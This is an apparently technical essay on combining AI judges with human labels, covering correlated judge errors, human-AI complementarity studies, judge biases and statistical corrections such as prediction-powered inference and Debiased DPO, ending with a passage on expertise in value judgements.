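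Whether the three AI judges should outvote the expert depends on their correlation, r. The expert's weight equals that of 1.58 independent AI judges. The three AI judges have the same combined weight when r is about 0.45, so they should outvote the expert only if r is lower. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the effective number describes how an average varies, not the exact odds after a unanimous vote. It also assumes that the expert's mistakes are unrelated to those of the AI judges.

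*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a case very close to copying. It compares stock-trading calls by versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, models from three different companies. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, so the three models together were equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right 64.9% of the time. It was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model.

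### How alike language models' mistakes are

Researchers have also found a lot of shared error on tasks other than trading calls, which may be unusual because one market move can make every model wrong at once.

The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), covers more than 350 models. It measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a set of about 14,000 questions, pairs of models did so 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or of similar size shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when they came from different companies.

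Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure. They calculated how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The adjustment matters because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. They had nine AI judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explained part of this, because more accurate models tend to be more similar to a good judge, but a clear effect remained after the researchers controlled for it.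 For example, one judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more capable Llama model 67% correct.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared mistakes affect a panel's accuracy. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been about 94% accurate. The actual panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member alone was 71.8% accurate. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

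| Panel of AI judges | Number | Correlation of errors | Effective votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Kohli, choosing the better of two answers | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *Unanimously Bullish*, trading calls | 3 | 0.96 | 1.03 |

Most of these correlations are close to 0.45, the point at which three AI judges stop outvoting the expert. A developer who has not measured r therefore can't tell whether the judges or the expert should prevail in the earlier example.

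Better weights did little to help Kohli's panel, because a mistake that nearly all the judges make is hard to outvote. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. Asking them to reason step by step made the panel slightly worse, because their errors became more correlated. A method that set weights to account for correlated errors helped on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority vote on another.

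A panel of models can outperform its best member, but it doesn't always. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations labeling product information for online shops outperformed every individual judge. Correlations between judges were 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for the same model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly 98.4% of the time, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

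Mixing model families may help less than the lower correlation suggests. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges will both accept a false claim, where p₁ and p₂ are now the rates at which each judge accepts false claims:

both accept = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both would accept 4% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%, and cutting the correlation to 0.26 only lowers that to 8.2%. Improving both judges so that each accepts 15% of false claims lowers the shared rate from 9.8% to 6.8%, even if the correlation stays at 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect from lowering the correlation between simple classifiers that read models' internal activations. Pairing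 models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared false acceptance only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly.

They also propose a check that needs no answer key. If two judges both accept that 61 is less than 72 and, in a separate question, that 61 is more than 72, both must have made a mistake. But the check misses cases where both judges accept the false claim and reject the true one.

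Some of these experiments used models that are now old. In a more recent test, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They took the most confident errors of two cheap classifier-style judges and checked whether ordinary AI judges repeated them. The AI judges repeated one classifier's errors 96.0% of the time and the other's 86.5% of the time, compared with about half if the errors had been independent. The companies' more expensive models also repeated these errors. On graded scales, the AI judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Part of this may come from a constant difference in strictness, which is easier to correct than mistakes scattered across items.

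### Adding people to AI judges

If AI judges mostly make mistakes on the same items, the obvious remedy is to add judges of a different kind. Kohli estimates that human panels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on the same sentence tasks, about twice as many as the AI panel. This comparison favours people because the human majority's answer was treated as correct, so a mistake shared by most annotators would have counted as the right answer.

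Three studies have tested the combination more directly. Rishub Jain, formerly of Google DeepMind, worked on all of them, so they aren't fully independent of each other.

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues in 2025 was the most successful. People and an AI rater with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority of the human raters was right 80.6% of the time. The AI rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched the most common one. The researchers kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the human majority otherwise. This combination was right 89.3% of the time.

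The log-odds rule shows why the routing was necessary. Based on accuracy over the whole set, the AI gets a weight of 1.96 and the human majority gets 1.42. If those weights were fixed, the AI's answer would prevail in every disagreement and people would add nothing. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time, so the AI's weight falls to 0.43 and the human majority's to 0.91. People were worth consulting on about 15% of the sentences. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably makes the gain look a little larger than it is.

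Jain and colleagues also tested nine forms of AI help for raters. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages worked best, raising the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. On hard sentences where the AI's verdict was right, this help raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and it did no measurable harm where the verdict was wrong. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did even better where the AI was right but significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, an effect researchers call over-reliance. In a later round, when the raters had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

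The method did not transfer well to a wider range of tasks. In May 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried it on questions about long documents, expert knowledge, facts and deception in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time and the human majority 49.9%. Combining their answers by confidence gave 69.3%, 0.4 percentage points above the AI alone. This time the researchers set the thresholds on separate items.

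People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so a perfect method for choosing between them would have gained 8.9 points over the AI alone. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items these were, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance. Raters who saw the AI's two most likely answers improved by 17.4 points on items the AI had got right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on items it had got wrong. The study was much too small to reliably detect an overall gain of 0.4 points. It also used only one small model and lay raters, who were unlikely to answer graduate-level science questions correctly. Xu and colleagues say the results could be very different with experts.

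In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including unsafe plans by AI agents, deceptive conversations and cultural knowledge. Groups of three people were about as accurate as Anthropic's Sonnet model, at 62.5% and 65.3% respectively. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, so picking the correct answer whenever either gave it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.60 for the errors of Sonnet and Gemini. People therefore gave a more independent second opinion than another AI model, though not a fully independent one.

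But Shi and colleagues could not find a reliable way to use this. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Even when they picked the best routing policy for each combination after seeing the test results, routing did 0.3 points worse on average than using the better single source.

AI assistance made people less independent. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups who saw three candidate answers from the model were right only 20.6% of the time. With Gemini and a method that split each task into smaller parts, the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In both cases, assisted people did better on items that the model got right, so overall accuracy barely changed and the loss was visible only when the items were separated. The researchers warn that these comparisons are observational, so something other than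 the assistance may explain part of the difference. Still, over-reliance appeared in all three studies, under several designs.

A label from a person who has seen the AI's verdict partly reflects that verdict, so weighting it as an independent human judgement counts the AI twice. It would probably be better to record the person's judgement before showing any AI advice, which Shi and colleagues suggest testing. Both they and Xu and colleagues found that people often know something the AI does not, but there is still no way to tell when they do.

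### What right answers can show about values

All these experiments needed an answer key. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind such results. Nitzan and Paroush also assume that group members have "identical objectives" and differ only in ability. Neither assumption holds when people disagree about how bluntly a chatbot should criticise someone's business plan.

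A developer can create a right answer by asking a different question, such as which reply most users prefer. A survey can answer that, so p has a meaning again and the log-odds rule can combine predictions. The rule is then a reasonable way to predict the majority's preference, but an absurd way to give people in the minority a say. Suppose that 70% of users reliably prefer the blunt reply and 30% the gentle one. Someone who honestly votes for the gentle reply every time never matches the majority on these questions. Even if that person agreed with the majority on 30% of a wider set of questions, their weight would be −0.85, and the rule would count their vote for the gentle reply as evidence that most users prefer the blunt one.

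Discounting correlated answers has the same problem. If the answers of a thousand people from one community have a correlation of 0.5, they count as about two independent votes. This may be right for a factual question, since they may all have learned the same mistake at school. But on a question of value, each person will have to live with the result, and they don't lose their claim to be heard by agreeing with their neighbours.

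Tests with right answers also tend to leave out contested questions. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets only if at least 90% of the reference labels were accurate and came from experts or curated answer keys. That rule is sensible in a study of mistakes, but it excludes many questions on which well-informed people disagree. The share of items on which people were right and Sonnet was wrong, 12.7%, therefore doesn't measure how often people's values differ from an AI judge's.

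Using an average human score as the answer key can hide disagreement among the markers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners marked essays from the Thai bar exam. On one contested answer, where the regulations gave no guidance, one examiner gave 1 mark and the others gave 7 and 8. Three AI judges gave between 5.5 and 6, and the study found that more capable models were no closer to the strict examiner's reading. A developer who selects AI judges by their agreement with the examiners' average will reject any judge that shares that reading, and so will side with the majority in a dispute about how to mark while appearing to test accuracy.

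Tests with right answers are still useful for questions of value, because most value judgements depend on facts. A judge that is wrong about the law on driving after a seizure is a poor judge of advice about a flatmate who still drives after having one, whatever its values. The results of the over-reliance experiments probably apply to value judgements too. People who adopt an AI's wrong answer about a fact may also adopt its view of what is tactful or fair, and without an answer key nobody would see the error rate rise.

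## Using human labels to correct bias in AI labels

An AI judge with a systematic bias consistently errs in one direction, for example by preferring long answers, so adding more of its labels doesn't average the bias out. Giving human labels more weight only reduces the share of the training signal that carries the bias. A developer can do better by having people and the AI judge label some of the same items, measuring how far they differ, and subtracting the difference.

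### Biases that AI judges have

AI judges tend to favour long or elaborate answers, answers in a particular position, and answers like their own. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen judges on lists of thirty answers of known quality. Before the main test, GPT-4o-mini, a cheap older model, compared pairs of answers with equal content. It always preferred the more elaborate answer, and it always preferred answers with markdown formatting. But it penalised answers padded with obvious filler, so it seems to favour the appearance of substance more than length.

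AI judges differ in whether they favor the first or second answer they see. The researchers' estimates imply that, with two equally good answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picks the one shown first about 80% of the time and DeepSeek-chat only about 8%. Developers can largely cancel this bias by asking the judge to compare the answers in both orders, but this has no effect on a preference for elaborate answers. When Xu and colleagues took a majority vote over both orders, the cheap judges still found only 61% of the best five answers, the same as before.

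Self-preference is harder to remove, because a judge favours the same style whichever answer comes first. Goel and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, which suggests that self-preference extends to closely related models.

The bias towards elaboration was strong in five cheap judges and weak in most of the more capable ones. Several of the capable judges found all five of the best answers without correction. Some of the capable judges were tested on only one to three lists, so the tests could have missed a small bias.

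### Why a larger weight is not enough

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, and the AI judge prefers A 75% of the time because A-type answers are longer. If a developer pools 500 human labels with 50,000 AI labels,

pooled preference for A = 60% + (AI share of the signal × 15 points).

| Human weight | AI share of the signal | Pooled preference for A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.0% | 74.9% |
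| 10 | 90.9% | 73.6% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| 1,400 | 6.7% | 61.0% |

A weight of 10 removes little more than one point of a 15-point bias. Getting within one point of the human figure takes a weight of 1,400. At that weight, the result depends almost entirely on 500 human labels, which have a standard error of about 2.2 points from sampling alone.

Adding more AI labels makes the result worse. With 500,000 of them, the same weight of 1,400 gives 66%. No finite weight gives exactly 60%, because the biased AI labels still count toward the result.

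### Measuring the gap and subtracting it

Now suppose the AI judge also labels the 500 pairs that people labelled.

| | Judge prefers A | Judge prefers B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People prefer A | 275 | 25 | 300 |
| People prefer B | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Total | 375 | 125 | 500 |

On these pairs the judge picks A 75% of the time and people pick it 60% of the time, a gap of 15 points. Subtracting 15 points from the judge's 75% on the other 50,000 pairs gives a corrected rate of 60%.

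The 500 human labels alone would also have given 60%, but the AI labels help show when the human sample is unusual. If the judge had preferred A on only 72% of the 500 pairs, compared with 75% of the large pool, the sample would probably contain too few pairs in which A is attractive. A human figure of 58% would then be too low, and the correction would raise it by three points to 61%.

This method is called prediction-powered inference (PPI), a name that Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023:

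estimate = human average + (AI average on the large pool − AI average on the human-labelled items).

*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians already had the same formula, called the "difference estimator". If the human-labelled items are a random sample of the pool, the two AI averages cancel in expectation, so the estimate is unbiased (right on average over many samples) however biased the judge is.

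It may still be imprecise. The error depends on how much the human and AI labels differ from item to item, so a judge that often disagrees with people adds noise. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic addressed this in *PPI++* (2023) by multiplying the bracket by a number λ. At λ = 1 the method is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it ignores the judge. With n human-labelled items and N others, the value that minimises the error is

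λ = covariance of human and AI labels / [(1 + n/N) × variance of AI labels].

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any λ fixed in advance. So λ, the weight on AI labels, affects only the estimate's precision, unlike the weights in the pooling example.

The table below applies these formulas to three judges. All three prefer A 75% of the time, while people prefer it 60% of the time. The judges differ in how often they agree with people on individual pairs. All figures assume 500 human labels, 50,000 AI labels and the best value of λ.

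| Judge agrees with people on | Standard error, PPI | Best λ | Standard error, PPI++ | Human labels alone needed for the same precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 85% of pairs | 1.6 points | 0.79 | 1.6 points | 990 |
| 75% of pairs | 2.1 points | 0.53 | 1.9 points | 640 |
| 65% of pairs | 2.6 points | 0.26 | 2.1 points | 530 |

With the weakest judge, ordinary PPI is less accurate than the human labels alone, which have an error of 2.2 points. PPI++ avoids this by giving the judge's labels almost no weight, but then 50,000 AI labels help only about as much as 30 more human labels would.

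### Debiased DPO

Training a model requires a corrected loss, because an average preference is not enough. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a general form of PPI++ in which the correction applies to a loss. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use the same idea in Debiased DPO, a version of direct preference optimization. It works as follows:

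1. The AI judge labels every pair that people have already labelled.
2. The developer computes the usual DPO loss on the large pool, using AI labels.
3. On the human-labelled pairs, the developer computes the loss twice, once with the AI labels and once with the human labels. The difference is the residual, an estimate of the error that the AI labels introduce.
4. The developer subtracts the average residual from the loss in step 2 and trains the model to minimise the result.

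If people and the judge agree on a pair, its residual is zero, so 375 of the 500 shared pairs in the example don't affect the correction. Of the other 125, 100 push the model towards B and 25 towards A.

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, apply a very similar correction to image generators and show how strongly it acts on each pair. Write a preference for A as 1 and for B as 0. The correction is equivalent to training on this target for each human-labelled pair:

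target = AI label + [(n + N)/n] × (human label − AI label).

With 500 human-labelled pairs out of 50,500, the multiplier is 101. If the judge prefers A and the person prefers B, the target is 1 − 101 = −100. If they agree, the target is their shared label. The method thus gives human labels much more influence, but only where they contradict the judge, which a single weight on all human labels cannot do.

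Because a target of −100 is not a valid probability, a model that memorised that one pair could keep lowering its loss without limit by pushing A's score down. The many similar pairs with AI labels restrain it, since the model has to score them all with the same parameters. The correction therefore depends on how the model generalises from one pair to another.

Human and AI labels often cover answers from different sources. For example, the human labels may come from an old public dataset with short answers, while the AI labels cover a newer model's long ones. A judge's length bias would then look smaller on the human-labelled pairs than it is in the pool. Xia and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each pair's residual by

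w = [p_AI(first)/p_human(first)] × [p_AI(second)/p_human(second)],

where p_AI and p_human are the probabilities that each source would produce the answer. If the newer model is twice as likely to write the first answer and three times as likely to write the second, the pair counts six times. The researchers estimate these ratios with a classifier that learns to tell the two sources apart.

The tests of Debiased DPO used three deliberately biased judges. One favoured the first answer when the choice was close, one favoured longer summaries, and one favoured text it was likely to write itself. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time. Target labels made up 20% of the data.

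| Task and bias | Plain mixture of labels | Debiased DPO | Target labels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive film reviews, position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue, self-preference | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The figures are win rates, measured for reviews against the starting model, for summaries against reference summaries, and for dialogue against the dataset's preferred answers. Debiased DPO closed roughly half the gap between the plain mixture and target labels for reviews, and about a third for the other two tasks. Reweighting for different sources added 0.6 points on summaries, which is within the margin of error.

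The "human" labels in these tests came from AI models. A sentiment model labelled the reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the summaries and dialogue and also judged the results. The experiments therefore show that the method can shift training from one model's preferences towards another's. When GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training, judged the summaries, the improvement was 2.2 points instead of 2.8. The researchers trained each model only once, so the margins of error leave out variation between training runs.

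Debiasing also reduced the number of target labels needed. With Haiku as the evaluator, Debiased DPO with 10% target labels won 73.4% of summary comparisons, while a plain mixture with 30% won 72.5%. With GPT-6 Luna as the evaluator, the two were about equal. Xia and colleagues also prove a bound on the trained model's error. The human labels' contribution to this bound depends on the rate at which the AI judge disagrees with people, divided by the number of human labels. If the judge disagrees half as often, half as many human labels keep that term the same.

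A second method from the same researchers, DIPO, estimates preference probabilities without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. They added a term that depended only on the target labels, which comes close to testing a heavier human weight on top of debiasing. At a strength of 1, the term raised the win rate for summaries from 69.8% to 75.8%, and a strength of 1.5 brought no further gain. But the term also weakens the penalty for moving away from the starting model, halving it at a strength of 1, which may explain part of the improvement.

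Pham and colleagues report that their image models approached the quality of full human supervision with a quarter of the human labels. In their example of bias, an AI judge favours coherent content and consistent style, while people care more about photorealism. They also warn against "double-dipping", or training the AI judge on the same human labels that are later used to correct it. The judge may memorise those labels and agree with people on nearly every pair that both have labelled. The measured gap then shrinks towards zero, but the bias in the rest of the pool remains. A developer who fine-tunes a judge on human data should keep a separate set of human labels for the correction.

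### Choosing which pairs to label

All of this assumes that the shared pairs are representative. Developers often choose pairs for other reasons, for example because the reward model is uncertain about them and a label would be informative. Choosing pairs this way can expose a previously hidden bias.

Suppose an AI judge picks the longer answer 10 percentage points too often on coding questions and 10 points too rarely on requests for personal advice. On an even mix of the two, these errors cancel, so a check of the judge's average bias would find nothing wrong. If the developer then picks pairs that are 80% coding questions, the errors no longer cancel, and the same judge favours longer answers by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average.

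In September 2026, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, proposed choosing pairs with this problem in mind. Their model gives a human label the log-odds X·θ, where X describes how the two answers differ and θ is what people value. An AI label has the log-odds X·θ + W·a, where W describes features that sway the judge and a is the strength of the bias. The developer has to estimate θ and a together. With one number for each,

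useful information about θ = total information about θ − (overlap² / information about a).

The overlap is large if the chosen pairs don't separate people's preferences from the judge's bias. For example, if the more accurate answer is always the longer one, a judge's choices could reflect a preference for accuracy or for length. Such pairs contribute little, even though they look informative. The proposed method, nuisance-adjusted optimal design, picks the pairs that leave the most useful information after accounting for the bias, and gives priority to errors that would most change the trained model's behaviour.

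Du and colleagues tested the method on archived votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. They used 17 judges and 15 budgets, with 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 AI labels. They mainly measured regret, the loss from using the learned preferences instead of a reference they fitted to separate human data. Average regret was 29.1% lower than with an otherwise identical method that ignored the overlap, and 59% lower than with random selection.

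Accuracy at predicting people's choices was almost the same, at 58.27% compared with 58.21% for the method that ignored the overlap. A better estimate of how strongly people prefer an answer can change a trained model's behaviour even if it doesn't change which answer ranks higher. Even so, these results are weak evidence that users would notice a difference, especially since the regret figure depends on an estimated reference.

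The new method also needs past data to learn which features sway the judge. In a simulation with 960 current labels from each source, it did worse than the simpler method when past data were scarce, about the same with roughly 960 past examples, and better with twice as many. A developer with little past data on a new judge may be better off with the simpler method.

Another way to deal with selection is to record how likely each pair was to be chosen and divide its label by that probability, so that frequently chosen pairs don't dominate. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, do this for leaderboards that use earlier votes to pick the next comparison. They prove that unless the judge is perfect, a platform must keep choosing some comparisons at random for its estimates to remain reliable. The same caution applies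 to a developer who asks people only about pairs on which AI judges disagree, because that developer will never see the biases that all the judges share.

### Gold and silver labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

*Skywork-Reward-V2* uses human "gold" labels to guide and check the AI "silver" labels that train the reward model, but it has no formula for subtracting bias. To guide the AI judges, the prompts show them similar gold examples before they label a pair.

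The developers drew up to eight similar pairs from an unchecked pool for each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, but only one for each pair it got right with 90% confidence. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. The developers then automatically filtered tens of millions more and trained the final reward models on 26 million pairs.

They tested the parts of this process separately in the first round, using average scores on reward-model benchmarks. Filtering the data with AI judges alone improved the score by 0.1 points, which may be noise. Human filtering improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the AI judges similar gold examples raised the score by 0.9 points over AI judging without them. Adding 12 million unfiltered pairs to the small starting set did not improve the score.

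A second test compared ways of collecting the human labels.

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new labels (starting point) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI tools and a strict procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The first gain is smaller than the 0.6-point difference the developers found between batches of data before any relabelling. Ordinary clicks may therefore have added nothing, and most of the benefit came from the tools and the procedure. This counts against giving every human label extra weight just because it is human. The gold labels are also not purely human. The annotators had to make the final decision themselves, but they read AI-written notes first, and people who see an AI's opinion tend to adopt some of its errors.

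The finished models seem less susceptible to style. On a benchmark that sets good content against attractive presentation, the main 8-billion-parameter model scored 86.5% on the hardest comparisons, while a leading earlier model almost nine times its size scored 54.0%. The process isn't guaranteed to remove bias, though, because developers can use gold labels only to choose the best of the versions they train, and the labels reveal only the errors that appear in the gold set.

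### When the bias can't be identified

Some developers try to remove length bias without any human labels. They add a length term to the Bradley-Terry model,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(quality(A) − quality(B) + c × [length(A) − length(B)]),

and let the software estimate c from the judge's choices. Xu and colleagues prove that this cannot work. Suppose a long answer beats a short one by one point, and their lengths differ by one unit. The judge may add a point for length to two equally good answers, in which case c is 1, or the long answer may really be a point better, in which case c is 0. Both explanations predict exactly the same choices, for this pair and every other. When the researchers collected 26 times as many comparisons, they gained no information about c at all.

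The software still reports a number, because it assumes that quality is unrelated to length. If that assumption is false, the correction lowers the scores of thorough answers. On SummEval, a collection of summaries scored by people, longer summaries tended to get higher scores, and correcting for length cut the share of the best summaries that the method found from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, where GPT-4 provided the reference rankings, the share of the top two answers found fell from 58% to 52%. A correction for length and formatting raised accuracy from 58% to 86% on a set of trick questions whose worse answers look attractive, but in that test the researchers fitted the correction to human labels.

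One solution is to write the same content in a short and a long version. Because the two versions are equal in quality, the judge's choice between them shows how much it favors elaboration. Another is to apply the correction only if the corrected scores agree with a few trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. In 6,000 trials with ten trusted labels each, this check never approved a harmful correction, although the data are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. It also rejected many useful corrections, approving only 34% of them with ten labels and 59% with forty.

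Methods that compare the judge with people, such as PPI and Debiased DPO, measure the whole gap between them, whatever causes it, so they don't need a theory about length. But an average gap can hide errors that differ by topic. Suppose the judge matches people on coding questions but overrates A by 30 points on personal advice. The average gap on an even mix is 15 points, and subtracting 15 everywhere would underrate A by 15 points on coding and still overrate it by 15 on personal advice.

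### When the items change

The gap between the judge's and people's preference rates may be different on new items. In the example with 500 shared pairs, the judge prefers A on 275 of the 300 pairs where people prefer A, and on 100 of the 200 where people prefer B. Suppose people prefer A on only 30% of the pairs in a new batch, and the judge's two error rates stay the same. The judge will then prefer A on 0.3 × 91.7% + 0.7 × 50% = 62.5% of the new pairs. Subtracting the old gap of 15 points gives 47.5%, far above the true 30%.

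Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from medical testing that handles this case. If s₁ is how often the judge chooses A when people do, and s₀ is how often it chooses B when people do,

corrected preference for A = (judge's preference for A + s₀ − 1) / (s₁ + s₀ − 1).

For the new batch this gives (0.625 + 0.5 − 1) / (0.917 + 0.5 − 1) = 30%, which is correct. On the original data, though, the estimate's standard error would be about 4.1 points, nearly twice that of the human labels alone. The formula also fails if the error rates change, as they might when a model learns to write longer answers that the judge overrates. A developer therefore needs fresh human labels as training changes the model's answers.

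### How few human labels are enough

The number of human labels needed depends mostly on how well the judge tracks people from item to item. PPI++ has to estimate λ from those same labels, and with very few of them the estimate can be so poor that the method does worse than ignoring the judge. For data that follow a bell curve, Mani and colleagues show that PPI++ helps only if the correlation between human and AI labels exceeds

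1/√(n − 2).

For the AI judge to help, the correlation must be above 0.24 with 20 human labels and above 0.14 with 50. These thresholds are only a rough guide because choices between two answers don't follow a bell curve. The judge in the earlier example, which agrees with people on 65% of pairs, has a correlation of 0.24, so it would start to help at around 20 labels, but only very slightly. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same labels to set λ and to calculate the margin of error tends to make the margin too narrow. Splitting the labels in half avoids this but raises the threshold.

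Adding more AI labels reduces the need for human labels only up to a point. With unlimited AI labels and the best λ, PPI++ multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the AI and human labels. Doubling that number requires an r of 0.71. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it scores, no debiasing method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

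This limit matters most for the newest models, because they may be better than any available judge. It is consistent with the image experiments that needed only a quarter of the human labels, because those experiments measured the quality of trained models, which doesn't necessarily improve in proportion to the number of labels. An AI judge can also be better at comparing images than the generator is at making them.

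Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels produce a 95% confidence interval less than 10 points wide. The example is unusually easy because the judge approves 30% of all answers and is known to approve 30% of wrong ones, so the corrected score is zero and the interval, which can't go below zero, loses its lower half. Estimating a preference near 60% to within five points either way takes about 370 human labels without a judge, and roughly 290 with a judge that agrees with people on 75% of pairs. These numbers are for a single average, so a developer who wants separate corrections for coding, medical advice and privacy needs a sample of about that size for each.

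### What if the human labels are wrong?

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people agree or that some procedure has settled their disagreements. If the human labels are wrong, the correction moves the AI labels towards those mistakes, and the statistical guarantees still hold because they only cover matching the human labels.

Using human labels to correct AI labels can make training data worse on factual questions. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI rater was more accurate than the human majority, so correcting it towards that majority would have made its labels less accurate. The labels used for correction should come from gold questions or from specialists who check their answers.

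On questions of value, human labels are the right standard, but a single click can misreport what someone wants. If one click in five is wrong at random and people choose A 60% of the time, then about 67% of their settled preferences favour A. Debiasing would bring the AI labels to 60%, which is still about seven points too low. Errors in a constant direction are harder to notice. If tired annotators share the AI judge's preference for answers that look thorough, the measured gap between their labels and the judge's will be small, and both will keep rewarding length.

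The correction also reproduces the views of whoever supplied the 500 labels. Suppose they all came from young crowd workers in one country, who prefer the blunt answer 60% of the time, while the chatbot's users as a whole prefer it 45% of the time. A perfect correction would move an AI judge from 75% to 60%. If the judge had started at 45%, the same procedure would have moved it 15 points away from the users' rate.

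## What expertise means when the question is about values

A model trained on corrected labels takes on the views of the people who supplied the human labels. Choosing those people for their expertise is usually safe on factual questions, but on questions of value, "expertise" can mean knowledge of a field, care in labelling, skill in moral reasoning, or first-hand experience of a situation. Few people have all four, and each helps with a different part of an answer.

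### A patient who refuses dialysis

Suppose a 74-year-old man with failing kidneys tells a chatbot that his doctors recommend dialysis, which would mean three hospital sessions a week of about four hours each. He wants to refuse, and asks whether his daughter is right to call him selfish. In answer A, the chatbot tells him he owes it to his family to try. In answer B, it describes what would probably happen with and without dialysis, and asks how he wants to spend the time he has left.

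A kidney specialist can check the medical claims, such as how long people in the patient's condition tend to live with or without dialysis, and whether he could try it and stop later. The specialist's labels deserve much more weight on these points. But medical knowledge doesn't settle whether six more months are worth three days a week in hospital. Someone who has spent a career keeping people alive may also lean towards treatment, and a single label on the whole answer would reflect both that leaning and the medical knowledge.

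A careful annotator reads both answers in full and applies the guidelines consistently. This helps with every part of the question, although a careful annotator can also apply a bad guideline perfectly. Consistency is also not neutral between values. In the harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the more consistent raters were also stricter.

Someone skilled in moral reasoning might notice that the daughter's accusation mixes two questions, whether her father has a right to refuse and whether refusing would be unkind. They might add that the duty in Answer A, taken seriously, would oblige him to accept almost any treatment. These points improve the reasoning but don't settle how much he owes his daughter.

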